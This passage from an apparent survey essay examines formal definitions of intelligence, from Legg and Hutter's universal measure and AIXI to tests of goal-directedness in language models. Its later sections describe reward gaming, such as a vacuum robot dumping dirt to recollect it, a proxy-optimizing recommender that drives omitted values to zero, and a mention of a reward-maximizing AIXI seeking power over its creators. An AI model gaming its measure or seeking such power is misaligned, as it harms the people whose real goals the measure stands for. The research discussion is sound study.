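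Legg and Hutter recognise that it is artificial for rewards to come from the environment. Strictly speaking, they write, a reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, not something that particular agents receive from the universe. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to that state, but they fold this system into the environment for simplicity.

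Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function u over whole histories. Their version maximises the expected value of u, so its percepts need contain only observations. The environments keep their weights. Since universal intelligence is expected performance over this weighted mixture, replacing the reward sum with u also gives a measure of how well any agent serves a chosen utility function. They are partly motivated by safety, because an AIXI that maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense, and they would like people to be able to specify its goal.

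The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough beginning of a history almost determines its utility. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press it eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best time to press it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function.

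The definition also has to handle programs that stop producing percepts partway through. One interpretation is that the agent has died. In one example, a safe action earns 1 per step, while a risky action earns 2 but carries a 50% chance at each step that the agent dies before receiving the reward. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is then worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3.

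Wyeth and Hutter's alternative treats the missing percepts as unknown to the agent and assumes the worst possible continuation. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, this gives the same values as treating them as death. But in the example every reward is at least 1, so the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step. Always taking the risk then has a value of 4/3, which is higher than the value of the safe policy. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's failure to predict anything tends to coincide with death, but they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

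Their generalisation allows many more goals, but it still scores histories of actions and percepts. A goal about a square the robot cannot see would therefore need something like Hibbard's model-based approach.

### Dependence on the reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the programming language, or universal machine, used to describe it. For any two machines, the difference in complexity is limited because each can run a translation program for the other. But if the translation takes 10 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 1,024. Suppose environment A takes 5 bits and environment B takes 15 bits on one machine, and these lengths are swapped on another. An agent that masters only A adds 0.031 to its score on the first machine and 0.00003 on the second. An agent that masters only B gets the opposite result, so changing the machine can reverse the two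 agents' ranking.

Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* showed that the measure can be unbiased only if the choice of machine is restricted. His *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011) then adapted the measure to finite state machines and proved a "No Free Lunch" result for that version. Such results show that no agent is better than any other on average if all problems count equally, since, for instance, for every environment that rewards going left, another rewards going right.

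Legg and Hutter had already replied to critics who used such theorems to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They pointed out that the theorems do not apply because the environments are not weighted equally. This is correct, but it means that whether one agent is better than another depends entirely on the weights, so it matters a great deal where the weights come from.

Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of machine can give every policy the same score. They used a slightly different version of the measure, with discounted rewards and some environments that may stop. In one of their constructions, the agent cares only about its first m steps. Every program on the machine starts with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. All scramblings have the same weight, so the agent's choices make no difference on average.

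Another construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. An AIXI built on a machine that gives this environment a very large weight follows the policy as long as it expects more than some threshold reward from doing so. If the threshold is 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, AIXI gives this environment a probability of about 91% and therefore expects at most 0.09 from deviating. Following the policy never produces evidence against this environment, because it looks exactly like the normal one until the agent deviates.

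A dogmatic prior can lead AIXI to absurd results. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, suppose a policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that policy keeps following it and averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2.

One can also rig the measure in the same way without changing the agent. If the reference machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where an ordinary AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and the best agents score at least 0.999. One can also choose a machine on which doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The motionless vacuum robot, which was optimal under a measure made to suit it, can therefore be almost maximally intelligent under the right reference machine.

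The choice of machine does much less harm in pure prediction, where it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions and may never try the one that would reveal its mistake.

Legg and Hutter had acknowledged the problem in 2007 and suggested using only very simple reference machines. They expected that the choice between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter consider several stricter remedies, but none of them settles the matter:

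- One could require short translation programs to and from some standard machine. But someone still has to choose the standard, and the limit would have to be tight. With a threshold of 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the normal one.
- Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another. The probability distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist.
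- One could drop the weights and call an agent optimal if no other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Every policy passes this test, because for each one there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals.
- An agent could explore more than AIXI does, which helps it overcome a bad starting point. But it may have to try actions that it knows are probably very dangerous, and better exploration does not make the measure itself less arbitrary.

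Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which is a concession because Hutter invented AIXI and helped write the original definition. Their examples use machines that they call unnatural, so a measure based on an ordinary, simple machine may still be useful. But that measure would depend on human choices, as a performance measure does.

### Turning the definition into a test

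Even with a fixed machine, nobody can compute Υ, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test, and compare intelligence with randomness. A truly random sequence has no regularities, but statisticians can check for only a limited number of them. If passing those checks were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would likewise rather keep a strong definition of intelligence and look for better tests of it.

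Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It avoids calculating complexity. Legg and Veness note that an earlier test, the C-test, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. The AIQ is instead the agent's average reward over a sample of randomly generated programs, each of which defines an environment. Because the programs are generated bit by bit, a program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs appear more often. An environment that several programs produce also comes up more often, whereas the original formula counts only the shortest program.

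Legg and Veness use BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine, and add an instruction that writes a random symbol. The agent's actions go onto the program's input tape. The program's first output symbol is the reward, from −100 to +100, and the second is the observation. Legg and Veness discard programs that need more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle, because there is no general way to tell whether a slow program will ever finish. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. Legg and Veness don't discount later rewards, because that would give the least weight to the cycles in which the agent has learned most.

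The AIQ test also runs each program twice, once with the sign of every reward reversed. A random agent therefore has an AIQ of zero, and an environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does adds nothing to any agent's score. Under the original formula, such an environment adds to every agent's score.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 cycles per program, the order from lowest to highest was:

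1. Random, which chooses every action with equal probability
2. Freq, which mostly repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores observations
3. Q(0), a simple form of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI

This is the expected order. In shorter runs MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, apparently because its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn, while the other agents kept their order. A more powerful learner can therefore score lower when time is short, which the informal ranking of learners by memory and foresight does not show.

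In runs of 50,000 cycles, giving MC-AIXI more time to plan its actions consistently raised its AIQ. Giving it a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight, though the results were too imprecise to be sure.

The sample included some environments that were not trivial. Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but many had more than 20, and when a program reached about 30 symbols, Legg and Veness often could not work out what the environment was doing.

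Legg and Veness offered the test partly as an answer to Hibbard. BF was the first and only reference machine they had tried, and it ranked the agents in a sensible order. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the positions of reward and observation. These are small changes to one language, so they are weak evidence of how the same agents would rank on a very different machine. Legg and Veness call the result one data point. They add that AIXI would do well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments before the test. Leike and Hutter's examples concern an AIXI that starts without such practice.

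The choice of machine also affects what kind of ability the test rewards. A language built around lists favours agents that are good with lists, and a very simple language favours abstract puzzles like those in IQ tests. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex machine could instead resemble the real world, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as in life. Such a machine would be much harder to build, and its designers would have to decide how likely each challenge is in life.

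Abstract environments may also be poor measures of human intelligence. Legg and Veness discuss a related test in which humans did no better than simple Q-learning. The environments had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

### Predicting and benefiting

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) uses four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap to evaluate six kinds of definition and find one that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI. By these criteria, a good definition should resemble the everyday concept, use exact terms, be fruitful for science and be as simple as the other criteria allow.

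Legg and Hutter's definition appears under intelligence as adaptation to an environment. Chen regards this as one of the views closest to a consensus, and cites a survey in which 56% of respondents accepted a related definition by Pei Wang, more than any of the eight alternatives. Chen also praises its simplicity, but raises four objections:

- It is too broad. Bacteria adapt, and tardigrades survive freezing and extreme pressure, but people hardly consider them intelligent.
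- It concentrates on reacting to the present environment and undervalues planning for the future.
- It has no connection with mental abilities. Migration is a successful adaptation for birds, but it is partly instinct.
- Nobody can test an agent in every environment, so any practical score will be biased towards the environments in the test.

The objection about planning does not apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, which counts future rewards and so gives a higher score to the agent that climbs the slide. Much the same is true of Chen's complaint that maximising external rewards favours greedy agents, such as a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for more. The greedy child would score higher only on a measure that scored each reward separately. The formula also partly answers the objection about breadth, because it gives degrees of intelligence. A tardigrade survives in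 many harsh places, but it would probably earn very little in environments that reward learning an arbitrary rule. The objection about testing is stronger, and the formula's dependence on a reference machine makes it more serious.

Chen's proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". It has three parts. Spontaneous prediction means simulating possible futures without an external prompt, as in planning, and revising them as new information arrives. Reactive prediction is fast pattern recognition, such as seeing that a truck is about to hit you. Chen calls the third part "gainability", the capacity to think of many possible actions, judge how good their results would be and benefit from the choice. A weather forecasting system does not benefit from its predictions, so it is not intelligent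 by this definition.

Chen would test a laundry robot by putting it in a simulated world with controlled weather and asking it when to put the clothes out and when to bring them in. A person could take the same test. The answers would measure prediction, and the final dampness of the clothes would measure benefit.

The dampness of the clothes is a state of the environment, so this part of the laundry test works like a performance measure. But in Chen's theory the agent decides what counts as a benefit, and may value its family or its country more than its own welfare. Comparing two agents with different values therefore requires choosing whose standard to use. The laundry test avoids this problem only because the tester has decided that dry clothes are good.

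Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide use are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with current agents that plan long software tasks and change course when a step fails. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, it would not matter whether such an agent predicts anything, as long as it succeeds. Chen requires the success to come from the agent's predictions, so a tester has to find out both what the agent achieved and how.

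## Where high performance and intelligence come apart

An agent can succeed without being intelligent. It may be lucky, follow a plan that someone else worked out, or have more money than its rivals. An intelligent agent can also fail because it has no means to act or no interest in the task. People who define intelligence by results have answers to all these cases, but most of them require looking at more than the results.

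### Luck

In the 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig imagine someone walking along the Champs-Élysées who sees an old friend across the street. There is no traffic nearby, so the walker starts to cross. Meanwhile, a cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes the walker. The outcome is terrible, but crossing was rational because nobody could have foreseen the door and such crossings usually go well. A walker with a radar for falling doors would have been more successful but, in Russell and Norvig's view, no more rational.

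Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a dull player does better than a clever one. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player receives the note after answering "yes" and loses it after answering "no". A clever player soon notices this and keeps saying "yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" in round 13. A player who has missed the pattern may happen to say "no" in that round and survive.

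The usual reply is to judge an agent by the expected results of its actions rather than the actual ones. In the later version of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig distinguish rationality, which maximises expected performance, from perfection, which maximises actual performance. Nobody could design a perfect agent without knowing in advance how its actions would turn out.

Russell and Norvig argue that this does not excuse a pedestrian who never looks and so has no evidence that a truck is coming. Crossing without looking is too risky, they say, and a rational agent would look first because looking improves its expected performance. Suppose that meeting the friend adds 1 point, being hit subtracts 10,000, and looking subtracts 0.01. A truck is coming one time in 1,000, and looking always reveals it.

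| Plan | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Stay on the pavement | 0 |
| Cross without looking | 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ −9.0 |
| Look, then cross if the road is clear | 0.999 × 1 − 0.01 ≈ 0.99 |

The careless pedestrian has therefore made a bad choice even on the days when no truck comes.

The calculation depends on the 1-in-1,000 figure, which could be either the agent's own estimate or the real accident rate. Russell and Norvig's definition uses the agent's percepts and built-in knowledge, so a pedestrian with the built-in belief that trucks always stop in time would be rational to cross without looking. If we use the real accident rate instead, we may call an agent irrational for lacking information it had no way to get. We should use the agent's own probabilities to assess its reasoning, but the real accident rate to decide whether to let a robot cross real streets.

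Legg and Hutter's formula uses weights that don't depend on the agent's beliefs. In a version of the note game where only survivors keep their money, the clever player says "no" once as an experiment and "yes" from then on, while the dull player says "yes" only in even-numbered rounds. The dull player ends up with 10 of the 20 notes whether or not there is a gun. The clever player ends up with 19 without the gun and none with it.

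If describing the gun takes ten extra bits, the game with the gun has 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary game. With the ordinary game's weight set to 1, the clever player scores 0.95 and the dull one about 0.50. The dull player would score higher only if the game with the gun had more than 90% of the ordinary game's weight. Legg and Hutter want agents to gain on average from preferring simple explanations, even if this sometimes leads to disaster.

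### Answers worked out in advance

Judging agents by expected performance allows very simple machines to count as rational. Most clocks perceive nothing, so Russell and Norvig consider a clock rational if it keeps moving its hands. It is still rational if it shows the wrong time after a trip from California to Australia, because it had no way to detect the journey. If the manufacturer had known about the trip and built in a mechanism to reset the hands on the right day, the clock would perform better, but Russell and Norvig would credit its designer with the intelligence.

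Evolution can also build successful behavior into an animal in advance. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle continues to the nest and still goes through the motions of plugging it. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, then checks inside before bringing it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times without changing her plan.

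In Russell and Norvig's view, these animals lack autonomy. In 1995 they called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. They allow an agent some built-in knowledge, because without any it would have to act at random, but they think it should learn what it can to make up for gaps and errors in that knowledge. A vacuum robot that learns where new dirt tends to appear will do better than one that doesn't.

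Autonomy improves performance only if there is something to learn. Russell and Norvig accept that in a completely known environment an agent can act correctly without perceiving or learning anything, although such an agent would be fragile. Their definition of rationality therefore allows for an agent whose designer worked out every correct action in advance.

The extreme case is a lookup table that contains the right action for every sequence of percepts. In 1995 Russell and Norvig gave four reasons why this approach is bound to fail:

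- The table would be impossibly large, even for chess.
- The designer would need a very long time to fill it in.
- The agent would be lost if the environment changed unexpectedly.
- Even with a way to learn, it would take forever to learn the right values for all the entries.

These are practical objections. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that the table produces the desired behaviour, and that just calling it unintelligent is not enough.

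Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), considers defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He describes a machine that satisfies this definition but, he argues, has no intelligence at all. There are only finitely many conversations short enough to type in an hour, so a huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

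Block's machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour by looking up stored replies, but in his view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information quite differently. He only excludes certain ways of producing behaviour, such as this kind of lookup.

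One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for a one-hour test, which is more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is criticising a definition. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later calculated how much information physics allows a machine to store and transmit, and concluded in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test of a few seconds at most. Block's point about the definition still stands, but an hour of sensible conversation is strong evidence that a real machine is doing more than looking up whole conversations.

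Another response is to require that an intelligent system avoid searches whose computation grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block thinks this concedes his argument, because the new condition concerns how the machine works inside. He also doubts that it would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer could answer exactly as you would by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. Its computation need not grow exponentially, but Block thinks it would not be intelligent. This example is less convincing than the list of conversations, because the simulation would reproduce everything that happens in your brain.

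A lookup table could, in principle, also score well across many environments. In Legg and Hutter's framework, there are finitely many possible percepts at each step, and the rewards in any environment never add up to more than 1. The part of the total score that an agent earns after step n therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows. A finite table that copied the actions of AIXI, their ideal agent, up to a late enough step would score almost as high, whatever it did afterwards. It would even seem to learn, since each entry depends on everything that has happened so far.

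Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, writing that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it solves a huge range of problems. That is reasonable if the agent really does solve all those problems. But real tests cover only a few situations, and a machine with stored answers may fail on a question its designers did not prepare for. New questions are therefore a better test of intelligence than familiar ones.

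### Power without intelligence

An idiot king can get more of what he wants than a brilliant peasant. Someone who learns the password to an abandoned bank account full of money can do things that Einstein could not, without having become any cleverer. Conversely, a brilliant AI may receive plenty of data, but if its computer has no screen, network connection or robot arm, it changes nothing in the outside world.

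Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without using its intelligence to affect anything. They set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Block's idea of a capacity offers a better answer for the isolated AI. A paralysed person still has the capacity to reply sensibly, because they would do so if their muscles worked. Similarly, we can ask what the AI would do if someone connected a screen.

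The cases of the king and the password owner are easier to deal with if every agent has the same means. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent can only send symbols to a test environment, so the king can't command his subjects and the password owner can't use the password. Ordinary IQ tests similarly give everyone the same time and allow no mechanical aids.

Even with equal outside means, one agent may have a faster processor, more memory or far more training than another. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" is meant to account for this. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because neither can do the other's work. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, "efficient" means dividing optimization power by the resources needed, or by the optimization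 that went into the system beforehand. Counting earlier optimization would also count against Block's machine, since its programmers did all the thinking.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid rating natural selection as highly as human engineers. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he argued that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce things far superior to living organisms. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing performance by resources makes little sense. He suggested using a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features.

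Random search shows what is wrong with the division. Each doubling of the number of tries adds about one bit of optimization power:

| Random tries | Typical optimization power of the best result | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | about 10 bits | about 0.01 |
| 1,048,576 | about 20 bits | about 0.00002 |

The method is equally unintelligent in both rows, but its efficiency falls by a factor of about 500. Dividing bits by operations can also hide a difference between minds. In Yudkowsky's example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he suspects that the second mind is much better designed.

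He conceded that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for comparing systems with the same resources. That comparison would rank only some pairs, because one agent may do better with a little computing time and another with a lot, as happened in Legg and Veness's tests. It can also be unclear which resources count as the same. Two processors may be interchangeable, but the memories a writer uses for an essay are not. Economists could compare unlike resources by their market prices, but Yudkowsky points out that those prices depend on how clever the people in the market are, so they can't be used to measure how clever the whole economy is.

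### Efficiency as part of the definition

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid the division in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They fix the machine and ask which program performs best on it. For a machine M, an environment E and a utility function U, a program l is bounded optimal if it maximises

V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

among all the programs that M can run. V is the expected utility of the resulting behaviour, including the consequences of acting too late. The textbook's rational agent always picks the best action, however much calculation it takes to find it. A bounded-optimal program only has to do as well as the machine allows.

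Suppose a parcel arrives on a conveyor belt every second. On a slow processor, a careful program takes ten seconds per parcel and correctly sorts 95% of the parcels it handles, while a quick program takes one second and correctly sorts 70%. The careful program can handle only one parcel in ten, so it correctly sorts 9.5% of all parcels, compared with 70% for the quick program. On a processor ten times as fast, the careful program handles every parcel and correctly sorts 95%, while the quick program still sorts 70%. Which program is better therefore depends on the processor, which is useful for a designer to know but does not provide a scale for comparing agents that run on different machines.

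In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. Designers can make a system highly skilled at almost any task with enough training data or built-in rules, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Block's machine scores very badly under this definition because it relies on vast built-in knowledge and cannot acquire new skills.

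Legg and Hutter oppose making efficiency part of the definition. If resource limits are unavoidable, they already affect every agent, so the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful computer, it would be strange to deny that machines using it were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. We would not call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

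They do describe increasing the "efficiency of intelligence", the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, as a key goal of AI. Their measure also gives higher scores to agents that learn from little data, since slow learners miss rewards while working out what to do.

The rat example is a good argument against dividing by brain size, but it doesn't work as well against Chollet's definition. If one student masters a subject in a week and another needs ten years to reach the same level, most people would consider the first more intelligent. People seem to take experience into account when they judge intelligence, even if they ignore brain size.

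### Ability without effort

A bored child can do badly on an intelligence test, and so can an agent whose goal differs from the tester's. Block notes that an intelligent being who perfectly feigned stupidity would still have the capacity to reply sensibly. Identifying that capacity requires asking how the being would behave if it had different beliefs or desires, which a single test score does not show.

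Psychologists test effort as well as ability. In one kind of test, people must do more and more work for each additional reward, and the tester records when they stop. In another, they try to solve anagrams, some of which are unsolvable, and the tester measures how long they keep trying.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which compares an agent's behaviour with random choices, approaches the problem through prediction. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, let the utility U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The policy that predicts the mouse best chooses each direction with a probability proportional to

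e^(βU).

The number β measures how consistently the mouse pursues the cheese. The odds of the mouse going toward the cheese are 4 to 1, so e^(2β) = 4 and β is about 0.69. If we double the utilities, β halves, so the predictions and the mouse's score of about 0.28 bits stay the same.

A mouse that goes the wrong way may have little interest in cheese or a poor sense of smell. An observer can use the score to distinguish these cases only if they know what the mouse smells. Suppose its nose indicates the correct side 80% of the time and it always follows its nose. If the observer's model includes the unreliable smell, the mouse gets the full score of 1 bit. If the model includes only the real position of the cheese, the mouse gets 0.28 bits and seems only weakly interested in cheese.

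Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier work, including *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, for confusing goal-directedness with performance. They define it instead as an agent's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. The score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

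All three quantities are expected values. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are too weak to do the task well. Random behaviour scores 0, and a score above 1 means the tester has misjudged the agent's abilities.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Their four tasks were:

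| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest possible tower of two blocks, using noisy measurements | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers despite random errors and distracting text | The same, and carrying out a plan |
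| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights beforehand | All of the above |

What a model could achieve in the information-gathering task is estimated by simulation. The model is first asked only to estimate the height of a block, and its errors are recorded. A simulated agent then makes errors of the same size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. With three blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two make 16.25 cm. Suppose a model's estimates are good enough for an average of 16.2 cm, but its actual towers average 15.9 cm. It has gained 0.9 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

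A model can get better estimates just by measuring more often. A single measurement is typically off by 10% of the block's height, which is 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging four measurements reduces the typical error to 0.4 cm, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.2 cm.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, particularly when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements when a task involved more than estimating heights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only a little.

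These results show that a model's performance on a large task can understate its ability on the parts. They are weaker evidence of a lack of effort, because a model may be unable to combine several abilities. Failing to repeat a simple measurement is the clearest sign of low effort, since the model can evidently take more measurements. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, which could make the smaller models look better than they are. They tested the models in March and April 2025, before much stronger ones appeared, and left out reasoning models because these often invented responses from the environment.

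### Which system a test measures

In 1995 Russell and Norvig described an agent as "agent = architecture + program", where the architecture is the computing device with its sensors and means of acting. A modern AI agent usually consists of a language model and software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. A test score measures the whole combination, and changing the software around the model can change the score considerably.

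A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The score compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number people need, so an AI that solves a game after many wasted moves loses points. The score rewards efficient use of experience, as Chollet's definition does, but doesn't count the computing time or money used to choose each move.

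According to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%. Both scores are correct. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while an adapted one can show how much a model achieves in a setup that suits it.

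Who deserves credit for the improvement depends on what the adaptation contains. Better general-purpose memory lets a model use abilities it already has, much as a notebook helps a person solve a long problem. But if the extra software contained hints about the games, part of the higher score would reflect its programmers' intelligence, just as the clock that resets itself on the way to Australia reflects its designer's.

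## When the performance measure differs from what people want

An agent with a high score has done what its performance measure rewards, which may not be what anyone wanted. Russell and Norvig's standard example is a vacuum robot that earns a point each time it sucks up dirt. Suppose it starts with two dirty squares and has an extra action, Dump, which tips the collected dirt back onto the floor. A robot that never dumps cleans both squares and scores 2. A robot that alternates between sucking and dumping can clean the same square 500 times in 1,000 steps and score 500. This is the highest possible score, because a robot has to dump or move before it can suck up dirt again.

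Scoring clean squares reverses the ranking. The dumping robot has one clean square after every odd-numbered step and none after every even-numbered one:

| | Points for dirt collected | Points for clean squares |
|---|---|---|
| Honest robot | 2 | 1,998 |
| Dumping robot | 500 | 500 |

*Intelligent Agents* warns that with a rational agent, "what you ask for is what you get". Subtracting a point for every dump would patch the first measure, the same remedy as for Abel and Ho's marathon runner. But a robot that gains nothing from dumping might still knock over a flowerpot and collect the soil, so the designer would have to think of every loophole. If the measure scores how clean the floor is, the robot gains nothing from either trick, which is why Russell and Norvig advise designers to measure what they want achieved in the environment.

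Collecting dirt is only a means to a clean floor, and even a small reward for a means can lead an agent to neglect the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either wait at a stepping stone or go on to a final goal worth M points. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it gets another chance. The designer mistakenly awards M/20 points for each step at the stepping stone. If M is 100 and each round takes about 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points per step, while waiting earns 5. The best policy under this reward is therefore to wait at the stepping stone forever.

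### What the measure leaves out

A measure of environment states can also fail. King Midas asked for a change in the world, that everything he touched should turn to gold, and starved because his wish made no exception for food. If visitors bring dirt into a house, a robot that scores points for clean squares can raise its score by locking the door. People want clean floors, but they also want to come in, and the measure leaves that out.

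*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when it is harmful to give a robot an objective that omits some of what a person values. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes that the person values. More of each is always better, but they compete for limited resources, so they cannot all increase indefinitely. The person gives the robot a proxy, a measure that stands in for what they want but includes only some of the attributes. The robot has no other connection to the person's utility, and it gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

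Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and the proxy is revenue plus engagement. If the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, it might go through these stages:

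| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, giving up a little diversity and well-being frees enough resources to increase revenue and engagement a lot, so true utility rises. Later, the losses outweigh the gains. In the last step, the system gives up all remaining diversity and well-being to increase revenue and engagement by 0.07 each. The proxy rises throughout, but true utility ends up lower than at the start.

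Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still reduce it to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

In the example, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. According to the main theorem, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low. This holds for every choice of proxy attributes that leaves at least one out, and for every method of optimization.

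The theorem also requires that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe it. This is typically true when each additional unit of something is worth less, or takes more resources, than the one before. It would be false if a unit of revenue always made up for a unit of well-being and used the same resources, because the system could then exchange one for the other forever without doing harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee.

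The theorem describes what happens in the long run to a machine that never stops. In the table, a designer who switched the system off at the third stage would be very pleased with it. An incomplete measure can therefore be useful when a weak system optimizes it, or for a short time, but become harmful when a stronger system optimizes it further. Good results in early tests are weak evidence that a measure is safe.

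### Penalties for side effects

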